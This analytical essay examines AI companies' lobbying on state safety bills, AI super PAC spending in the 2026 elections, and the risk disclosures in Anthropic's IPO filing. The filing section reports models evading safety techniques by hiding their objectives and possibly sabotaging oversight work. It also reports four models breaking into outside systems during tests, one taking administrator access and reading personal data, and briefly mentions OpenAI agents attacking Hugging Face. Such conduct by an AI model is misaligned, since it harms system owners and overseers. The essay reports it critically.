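In its letter, OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development and accepted that AI might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear harm. It used the seriousness of those harms as an argument against the bill, arguing that national security is a federal responsibility and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

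OpenAI's preference for federal rules would have been more convincing if it had named a federal rule with comparable duties. The letter endorses three bills in Congress. As OpenAI describes them, one would give the federal AI safety institute congressional backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None would have required much of OpenAI. The company also cited its safety commitments to the White House, but those were voluntary. So if California had followed OpenAI's advice, the company would have faced no new binding safety duties for the time being.

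Trade groups made similar arguments. In a joint letter, the software association SIIA (2024) and its allies told California senators that they shared the goal of safe AI but thought the federal government was already handling it. They objected to requiring developers to establish that a model would be safe before they began training it. That objection has some merit, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Individual companies can also benefit from a trade group's letter without signing it.

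Meta, Microsoft and Google also wrote long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that they focused on the bill's testing and safety requirements and said little about its protections for whistleblowers. Those protections cost a careful company almost nothing, so the companies couldn't make their usual complaint about expense. They may have had no objection to the protections, or may not have wanted to be seen objecting. Google declined to discuss the protections.

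Anthropic's letter, by contrast, broadly supported the bill despite some reservations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Anthropic had first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened, and Wiener accepted many of them. Anthropic therefore helped weaken the bill it later supported, which is consistent with either negotiating in good faith or trying to limit its own liability.

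OpenAI wrote to California again in August 2025, when the legislature was considering SB 53. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), doesn't name the bill. OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. In a public statement about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" and asked readers to imagine the Space Race with California's engineers tangled in state regulations on transistors.

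This opposition is revealing because SB 53 required so little. Wiener's office said in a press release on the California State Senate website that the bill turned voluntary commitments by companies including OpenAI into law. Such a law mainly takes away a company's freedom to change its commitments later, which may be worth a lot in a market where a delayed release is expensive. OpenAI may also have worried more about the precedent it would set for other states than about the bill itself.

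A year later the company had changed its approach. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). *OpenAI's Push on Regulation* (Willing, 2026) describes a proposal to amend SB 53 and pass "compatible" laws in other states, which could eventually become the basis of a national framework. At the end of that month, OpenAI also told the governor that it strongly supported a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026).

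The incident gave OpenAI a good reason to reconsider, and a company that was only pretending to worry could have blamed a contractor and dropped the matter. But SB 53 was already law by then, so opposing it would have achieved nothing, while helping to write the amendments gave OpenAI a chance to shape the version that other states might copy. Philip Morris's executives reasoned similarly when they decided that some tobacco law was inevitable.

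AI companies' response to New York's RAISE Act is less well documented. OpenAI praised the act when the governor signed a softened version in December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) says it has supported new transparency laws in several states. The biggest fight over the act took place in an election after it was signed.

### What companies want from a single national law

The industry's argument for preempting state laws with a national one has some merit. OpenAI counted about 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, and a small company would find it harder than a large one to follow dozens of different laws. *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the firms pressing for blanket preemption.

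"Blanket" is the campaigners' word, and it matters because preemption can take different forms. A federal law could replace state rules with stricter ones, which would make the public safer, or cancel them and put nothing in their place, which would be deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered something close to the second kind, a years-long ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint is closer to the first kind because it combines preemption with mandatory federal tests, though the tests couldn't stop a release.

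The order in which a company wants laws changed is a useful test of its motives. A company that mainly wants uniform rules should be content to keep the state laws until a federal law of similar strength is in force. A company that wants fewer rules has a reason to push for cancelling the state laws first and negotiate the replacement afterwards, when it no longer needs anything from Congress. Public First Action, the advocacy group that Anthropic funds, opposes preemption without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Amodei has also opposed broad preemption. This position is unusual because Anthropic has to obey the state laws itself, and it counts against the idea that every AI company plays down danger to avoid rules.

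### Super PACs on both sides

Both camps took the dispute into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The donors spent much of this money against each other, which the combined total doesn't show. The report treats the donations as a single effort to buy influence, which is a fair description only of the industry's interest in the outcome.

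Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's main donors: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million.

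Public First supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to two super PACs. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the first $20 million would support political candidates. In July, Anthropic said the group could use both donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This restriction has limited effect because paying for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported a total four times what Anthropic had given at the time. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money without such a restriction.

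Anthropic's $40 million is about twenty times what it spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter, but less than a quarter of 1 percent of its third-quarter revenue. That is too small an expense to be much evidence of sincerity.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the main contests, using figures from Sataua.

| Contest | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
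|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost by about 4 points |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
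| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed the signed law, but six months later a network that OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund spent $8.1 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Brockman and his wife donated personally, so the spending doesn't prove that OpenAI's welcome was insincere. Still, a legislator deciding whether to write a similar bill would probably give more weight to the spending than to the welcome.

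Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed, though Public First had spent nearly twice as much. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The network's backers may have been satisfied anyway if their purpose was to frighten other legislators. The crypto industry pioneered this approach, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks much of the industry's power in Congress depended on lawmakers' fear of its election record. Measuring a deterrent effect would require counting the bills that legislators decided not to introduce, which is close to impossible.

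After the New York primary the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White shows how spending on likely winners improves a network's record. The main crypto network boasted of winning 92 percent of its races, but it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

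The AI industry's largest spending in the general election backed Graham, who lost. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The elections show that wealthy people with a stake in AI paid large sums to stop state rules, and that a competitor with a similar stake paid large sums to protect those rules. The results don't show that voters favored AI regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, on a night when Democrats won control of Congress. Much of that probably had nothing to do with AI. Voters who did have AI in mind seem to have been thinking more about data centers than about whether a federal agency should test models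 for biological weapons.

### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. This matches Carpenter and Moss's view that industries loosen rules more often than they tighten them. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials talk about), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

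Seventeen interviews are enough to collect ideas about how influence works, but not to measure it. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, and an expert may mention agenda-setting because it is powerful or because colleagues often discuss it. The study also dates from 2024, before the super PACs existed.

Birhane and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead, coding 27 patterns of corporate influence. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which is also the main argument in OpenAI's letters of 2024 and 2025. News stories are a skewed sample, because journalists report public disputes more readily than private meetings. The narrative is convenient for companies, but it may also be partly true. If the European privacy law did halve the number of new apps, then regulation sometimes stifles innovation. The finding implies that a company can oppose a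 rule by arguing that it would stifle innovation, without claiming that AI is harmless.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work against oversight. They examine evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases, and argue that these encourage regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. By their account, a laboratory might describe a danger accurately, point to its own tests as the solution and so make a law seem unnecessary. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, which lists voluntary commitments, fits this description well, as does the White House accord. The paper argues how this could work but doesn't measure how often it happens. Its title also overstates the case, because the evaluations that a company offers in place of a law are the same ones lawmakers would need to write a good law, and Anthropic uses its own test results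 to argue for compulsory testing.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examines public comments, is the most systematic of the four studies. Anyone can send in a comment when an American agency considers a rule or asks for information. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control by burying regulators in technical material, and the researchers checked whether comments on AI fit that pattern. They collected 40 sets of comments from 10 agencies and kept 2,664 comments after removing short submissions and copies from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited, and compared its results with documents they had labeled by hand.

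Companies cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture has little support.

The study doesn't cover private meetings, where a laboratory can show officials test results that nobody else has. It counts the sources cited in comments but doesn't assess whether a comment was honest or which side it took. A company that can describe its own models also has less need to cite other people's research, so a lack of citations doesn't show a lack of knowledge. The comments may not matter much either. The paper mentions an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research it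 reviews, however, found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. If that also holds for AI, the influence must come from something other than the number of studies companies cite.

### How well a company's business predicts its position

If money determines what companies say, a company's position should be predictable from what it sells. The third column of the table gives the position that would most help each company's sales, at least in the short run.

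| Company | How it makes money from AI | What would help its sales | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to closed models, with hundreds of millions of consumers; some advertising | No delays before release; one set of national rules | Licences in 2023; no SB 1047 in 2024; since June 2026, federal tests that can't block a release, and preemption |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models, mainly for businesses | The same | SB 1047, once amended; federal tests that can block a release; no broad preemption |
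| SpaceX (xAI) | Access to closed models | The same | Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024 and a joint slowdown in 2026 |
| Google and Microsoft | Cloud services and software; Google also sells advertising | The same | No SB 1047; preemption, according to Tech Oversight |
| Meta | Advertising; it gave its main models away until it became more cautious in 2025 | No duties that continue after it publishes a model | No SB 1047; preemption, according to Tech Oversight |
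| Nvidia | Chips | More buyers at home and abroad | Looser export controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Stakes in AI startups | Few rules for young companies | No SB 1047; its founders fund Leading the Future |

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz all took the side that suited their business. Nvidia's position on export controls is perhaps the easiest to predict, since each control removes customers. It is reasonable to suspect these companies of bias, but the table doesn't show whether they would have thought differently without the financial incentive. People who already dislike regulation may, for example, be more likely to invest in startups.

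Anthropic and Musk don't fit this pattern. Musk had both a principled and a self-interested reason to support the bill, neither of which came from what xAI sells. He had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, and he was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is more informative because in August 2024 they sold nearly the same thing but sent letters taking opposite positions on SB 1047 within a day or so of each other. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts the reverse of what happened, though one could argue that Anthropic stood to gain from regulation because business customers value a certified product more than consumers do. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, so a fixed compliance cost would have taken a larger share of its revenue. If either company had wanted the bill in order to burden a competitor, it should have been OpenAI.

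The existing beliefs of Anthropic's founders are a better guide here. Several had left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and they hired people who agreed with them.

Eight companies are too few for a statistical test, and anyone who fills in the third column already knowing the fourth will be tempted to make them match. It is harder to force a match when a company's position changes over time. Meta became warier of open models at about the time its business plans changed, as the financial explanation predicts. OpenAI has sold access to closed models throughout, yet its position has changed repeatedly, so what it sells can't fully explain those changes.

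## What companies tell investors compared with what they tell the public

Nobody could sue OpenAI for being wrong when it wrote to California that a safety bill would slow innovation. But before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus, known in the United States as Form S-1, and buyers who lose money can sue over what it contains. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, was curious to read AI companies' filings because the companies are "legally bound to tell the whole truth" in them. The law requires less than the whole truth, so a prospectus is a weaker check on an executive's speeches than that description suggests.

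### What the law punishes

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if a company's filing contained a false statement about a material fact, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they investigated properly.

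The law gives companies a strong reason to add warnings. If the $81 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in November fell by a fifth because of a problem it had concealed, the buyers could claim about $16 billion. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of that claim would be worth about $160 million, and a lawyer can write a paragraph about the problem in a few hours. A company runs little risk by warning of a disaster that never comes, because its shareholders haven't lost anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission discourages generic warnings and requires a summary when the risk section runs past 15 pages, but these are mild deterrents.

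A company's warning that something could happen is weak evidence that it expects it to happen, but a statement that it has already happened is more informative. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when, they alleged, the company already knew about Cambridge Analytica. Since then, lawyers have had good reason to make clear when an incident has already happened.

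The State of AI pointed out in September that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. If AI killed everyone, no shareholder would be left to sue, so the threat of lawsuits can't make a company describe that danger accurately. The State of AI expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe as ordinary business risks such as regulation, liability and reputational damage.

### The warnings in Anthropic's filing

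Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and the prediction was about half right. The company did write that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of people losing their skills.

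The risk section makes up about 30 percent of Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares it with the risk sections in other technology companies' filings before they went public. Meta's had 15,600 words, and that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. Few people think quantum computers threaten human survival, so a long risk section is weak evidence that a company fears its product.

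*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result". It also warns that a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it, because the models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research, including safety research. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

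Some of the admissions describe events that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator and then read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals of their own. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. None of these disclosures would attract ordinary customers, and a false statement about any of these matters could lead to a lawsuit.

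Events also support Anthropic's warning to investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, so its safety positions do sometimes lose it business.

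### The filing beside Amodei's essays

Amodei had already discussed much of this in public. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also asked people to discuss the risks carefully and avoid "doomerism". Quartz quotes the warning but also reads the essay as an attempt to position his company. The table compares the prospectus with the essays he published before it, in September, and after it, in November.

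| Subject | Amodei's essays | Anthropic's prospectus | Wording in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Risks are serious, but good choices can make them "very small" | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as a concern that people inside and outside the company have raised | Stronger, but less personal |
| Anthropic's own incidents | "Similar, though less severe" than OpenAI's | Four models broke into real systems; one took administrator access | Stronger and more detailed |
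| Studying alignment | Current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" | The ability to measure alignment may decline | More pessimistic |
| AI that improves AI | Companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Anthropic will lose to rivals without it, in Mowshowitz's summary | Much weaker as a warning |
| Regulation | Anthropic supports it despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture | Anthropic supports it, but it could slow the company's growth | Same position, with the cost added |
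| Benefits | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | AI could bring cures "within reach" | Weaker |

Anthropic was at least as blunt with investors as with the public about incidents and failed safeguards, where an omission would be easiest to prove in court. It was more careful with investors about predicting cures for diseases. A missed date would be embarrassing in an essay, but in a prospectus it could give shareholders a reason to sue.

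The widest gap concerns AI that speeds up its own development. In September Amodei gave this as a reason for slowing down, and in November he asked for legal speed limits to stop it from going as far as it could. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing for investors makes self-improvement the core of its business plan. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a mocking blog post, likewise describes the company as presenting rapid self-improvement as essential to keeping up with its competitors.

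The two positions are compatible, because a company can think that everyone should slow down and also that it will lose if it slows down alone. Anthropic also warned investors that flaws in one model could pass into the next and compound, and that it might notice its own development speeding up only after it had happened. It mentioned that it was asking for industry-wide standards on the use of AI to build AI. But someone who read only the business plan would expect Anthropic to go faster, while someone who read only the essay would expect it to try to slow down. Anthropic selectively emphasized what each audience was more likely to welcome.

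Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did, which matched the September essay. But five weeks after the filing, when investors had already bought the shares, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Either Amodei had changed his mind, or the company had been more willing to give up revenue than investors could tell from the prospectus. The second explanation would count against critics' view that Anthropic exaggerates its commitment to safety, because the prospectus would have understated it.

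Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that a company seeking to burden its rivals would expect the opposite. But the warning comes from a risk section, which has little reason to mention benefits, because investors can't complain that a company failed to disclose an advantage. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose from the rules overall. Anthropic's statement that regulators have already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny is better evidence, because it is a claim about the past rather than a prediction.

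Lawmakers are a third audience. Lansing cites an October *Politico* report that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep control of how the government regulates it. That may be so, but in June Anthropic had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block releases, so the bill seems to be a more precise version of its public position. The Brussels documents showed a much bigger difference between OpenAI's public and private requests.

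### Candid or muted?

Journalists mostly found the filing remarkable. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning" and says Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. Reuters called the language extraordinary for a company that hopes to profit from the same technology. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the Reuters passage but responds "Yawn", and he thinks the risk to humanity is zero.

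Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it downplayed the danger. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The wording on existential risk supports him. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" without saying whether its executives share them. It also gave no probability, although Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

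His criticism fits other passages less well. Anthropic wrote in its own voice that AI systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Carpenter found another direct passage on page 186, well outside the risk section, about misaligned systems causing large-scale harm that their users can't see or understand. Anthropic could have left that passage out if it were only protecting itself from lawsuits.

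Mills and Mowshowitz compare Anthropic's filing with different things. The filing is very frank compared with other companies' filings, but it is more restrained than the chief executive's public statements about the worst outcome and about what the company would give up to avoid it. The second comparison is more useful for judging bias because the speaker is roughly the same in both cases.

Frankness about extinction may also do little to deter investors. Suppose a buyer accepts the bottom of Amodei's range and believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If that happened, her Anthropic shares would be worthless, but so would her bonds, her house and her other shares, so the danger gives her no reason to put her money elsewhere. A warning that Anthropic might give up a year of sales for safety would give her a reason, because other companies would go on selling. Mowshowitz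 thinks the filing plays down this willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The difference between what investors and the public were told doesn't show which group heard the company's real view. Amodei may be as worried as his essays suggest and have let the filing be softer to help sell the shares, or he may be less worried and have exaggerated in public to gain customers or influence. The lawyers may also have softened the filing without thinking about the share price, since they tend to reuse cautious phrases that have survived earlier lawsuits.

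The filing also cannot confirm that the essays were sincere. Amodei had publicly warned of serious risks for years, so Anthropic more or less had to repeat those warnings to investors. A prospectus that omitted them would have given unhappy shareholders strong grounds to sue.

Anthropic's filing counts against the theory that AI labs use fear to sell shares. ABC News reports that it opened with the prospect of faster science, economic growth and cures, and with a prediction that AI would change the economy more than electricity did. The company and its bankers had every reason to put their best sales argument first, and they chose these benefits over warnings about danger. They may still think that such warnings attract customers.

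### Warnings without promises

When a company warns investors that its models might cause a catastrophe, the warning does not oblige it to test more, slow down or stop releasing new models. The warning may even protect the company, since a shareholder who had read it would struggle to claim that the company had deceived them.

Warning about AI risks could hurt the company in a different kind of lawsuit, though. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone injured by an AI-assisted attack could quote those statements to show that Anthropic knew its safeguards were incomplete. A company that didn't believe its own warnings would have no reason to take this legal risk unless it expected the publicity to outweigh it.

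The rules on who controls Anthropic matter more than the warnings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. The trust with no financial stake still elects most of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote the management out, whether it puts safety ahead of profit or profit ahead of safety. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning to shareholders that directors and managers may be hard to replace.

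Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a body for AI safety. The founders' special share carries no right to profits, but their ordinary shares do, so they have money at stake in every decision to delay a model.

Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public interest is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model have no such right. The law also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results, and he wants it to file a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to people other than shareholders.

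Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty could still lead some investors to value the company's shares at a discount. If so, the founders accepted a lower price in exchange for more freedom to put safety first, which would be a costlier signal than issuing warnings. Nobody knows how large any discount is, because there is no otherwise identical Anthropic without the duty to compare it with.

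### What other listed companies disclose

SpaceX warned investors about different AI risks in its prospectus. It said that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, carried a higher risk of explicit images made without consent, misinformation and legal trouble. If Mills is right that nobody before Anthropic had warned investors about existential risk in such extreme terms, SpaceX's warnings were much milder than what Elon Musk has said in public for years about AI and human survival.

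Microsoft and Alphabet show a similar gap. In May 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the statement on extinction risk that Altman also signed. Microsoft's annual report two months later warned of flawed algorithms, biased data and damage to its reputation, but not of extinction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement too, while Alphabet's annual reports have treated AI mainly as a source of ethical, technical and legal problems that could hurt its brands. The executives signed as individuals, and both companies earn most of their money from businesses other than AI. The omission may only mean that their lawyers considered the danger too remote to matter to shareholders.

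Meta told investors and the public much the same thing. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears that AI would cause human extinction, and the company warned in its annual reports about misinformation, discrimination, copyright and the chance that its spending on AI wouldn't pay off. The gap between public and investor messages therefore appears at companies whose leaders have warned of extinction, but not at Meta. If executives thought extinction warnings raised share prices, they would probably include more of them in documents written for shareholders.

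Companies now routinely give investors general warnings about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation. Most of these companies buy AI rather than build it, and much of the increase probably came from lawyers adopting warnings they had read in other companies' filings. Anthropic gives general warnings too. Carpenter quotes one, "AI algorithms may be flawed", which Microsoft was already using in its annual report in 2018.

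OpenAI's prospectus should allow a better comparison when it comes out, because Altman's public warnings are about as strong as Amodei's. If it also mentions existential risk, that will be less informative than it was in Anthropic's, since OpenAI's lawyers now have an example to copy. Its account of particular decisions could be more informative. Reece mentions that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1, over safety. If the company repeats that explanation in its prospectus and the real reason was that the model wasn't good enough to sell, investors could sue.

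## Whether people without a financial stake say the same things

Anthropic's essays and its prospectus both come from people whose wealth depends on the company. An investigator can estimate how much that wealth affects what they say by comparing their statements with those of experts who own no shares, people who risked losing shares to speak, and the same executives before they had companies. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of wealth, mostly because the people who worry about AI tend to know one another.

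### How much an interested speaker can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't and wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. The listener knows about this motive and allows for it.

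Suppose the true risk from AI is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a company wants the public to think the risk is 0.1 higher than it is. The company can't credibly announce an exact figure. If people believed exact figures, a company that knew the risk was 0.5 would say 0.6. People would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and soon the figures would be uninformative.

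The company can still send two credible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". People who hear the first estimate the risk at 0.15, the middle of that range, and people who hear the second estimate it at 0.65. If the company knows that the risk is exactly 0.3, it wants people to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It does better with the low message if the risk is below 0.3 and with the high one if the risk is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

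| How much higher the speaker wants the risk to seem | Most messages that can be credible | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | none |

If a company exaggerates risk, its reassurances are more informative than its warnings, because "below 0.3" covers a narrower range than "above 0.3". If a company instead wants the risk to seem 0.1 lower than it is, the boundary moves to 0.7, and a warning means the risk is in the top 30 percent of the range. The warnings of September 2026 are therefore much more informative if the laboratories usually understate danger than if they usually exaggerate it. The model assumes that listeners know whether the speaker tends to overstate or understate the risk, and in this dispute they don't. It also assumes that the speaker knows the true risk, which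 no laboratory does.

*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a speaker who can visibly give up money has more ways to be believed. For example, a reputation for building powerful, dangerous AI might be worth $10 million in sales to any company, and a company that really fears a catastrophe might give up another $50 million to get people to act. Companies with and without that fear would both issue a warning if it were free, or if it came with a delay that cost $5 million. If the delay cost $30 million, only the frightened company would issue it. A warning is therefore evidence of real fear only if it costs more than a company without that fear would gain by being believed.

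### Surveys of AI researchers

In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, more than half put the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is central to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Alexander (2026), the best-known defence of the laboratories' sincerity. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Katja Grace, who leads the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, conducted the survey, the latest of her four surveys of AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

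*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. It reports that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes the 38 percent to a question about how AI that outperforms humans at every task would turn out.

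*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the researchers were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. A minority of very worried people pulled the mean up. A different group, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. That is twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader question includes this outcome. Few of these researchers can have had a settled number in mind, so the rise to "more than half" in 2024 may owe as much to wording as to growing alarm.

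Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. The median researcher in 2023 gave 5 percent, while the 2024 result implies a median of at least 10 percent. By these numbers, Amodei is somewhat more worried than a typical researcher, but the gap is too small to suggest that he is making the danger up.

Worried people may also be more willing to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, a survey would find that half of researchers were worried when only a third were. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing the response rates of different groups, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who never replied. Self-selection can have a strong effect, as in the Harvard study. Its audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and their median estimate before the event was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median on almost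 the same question.

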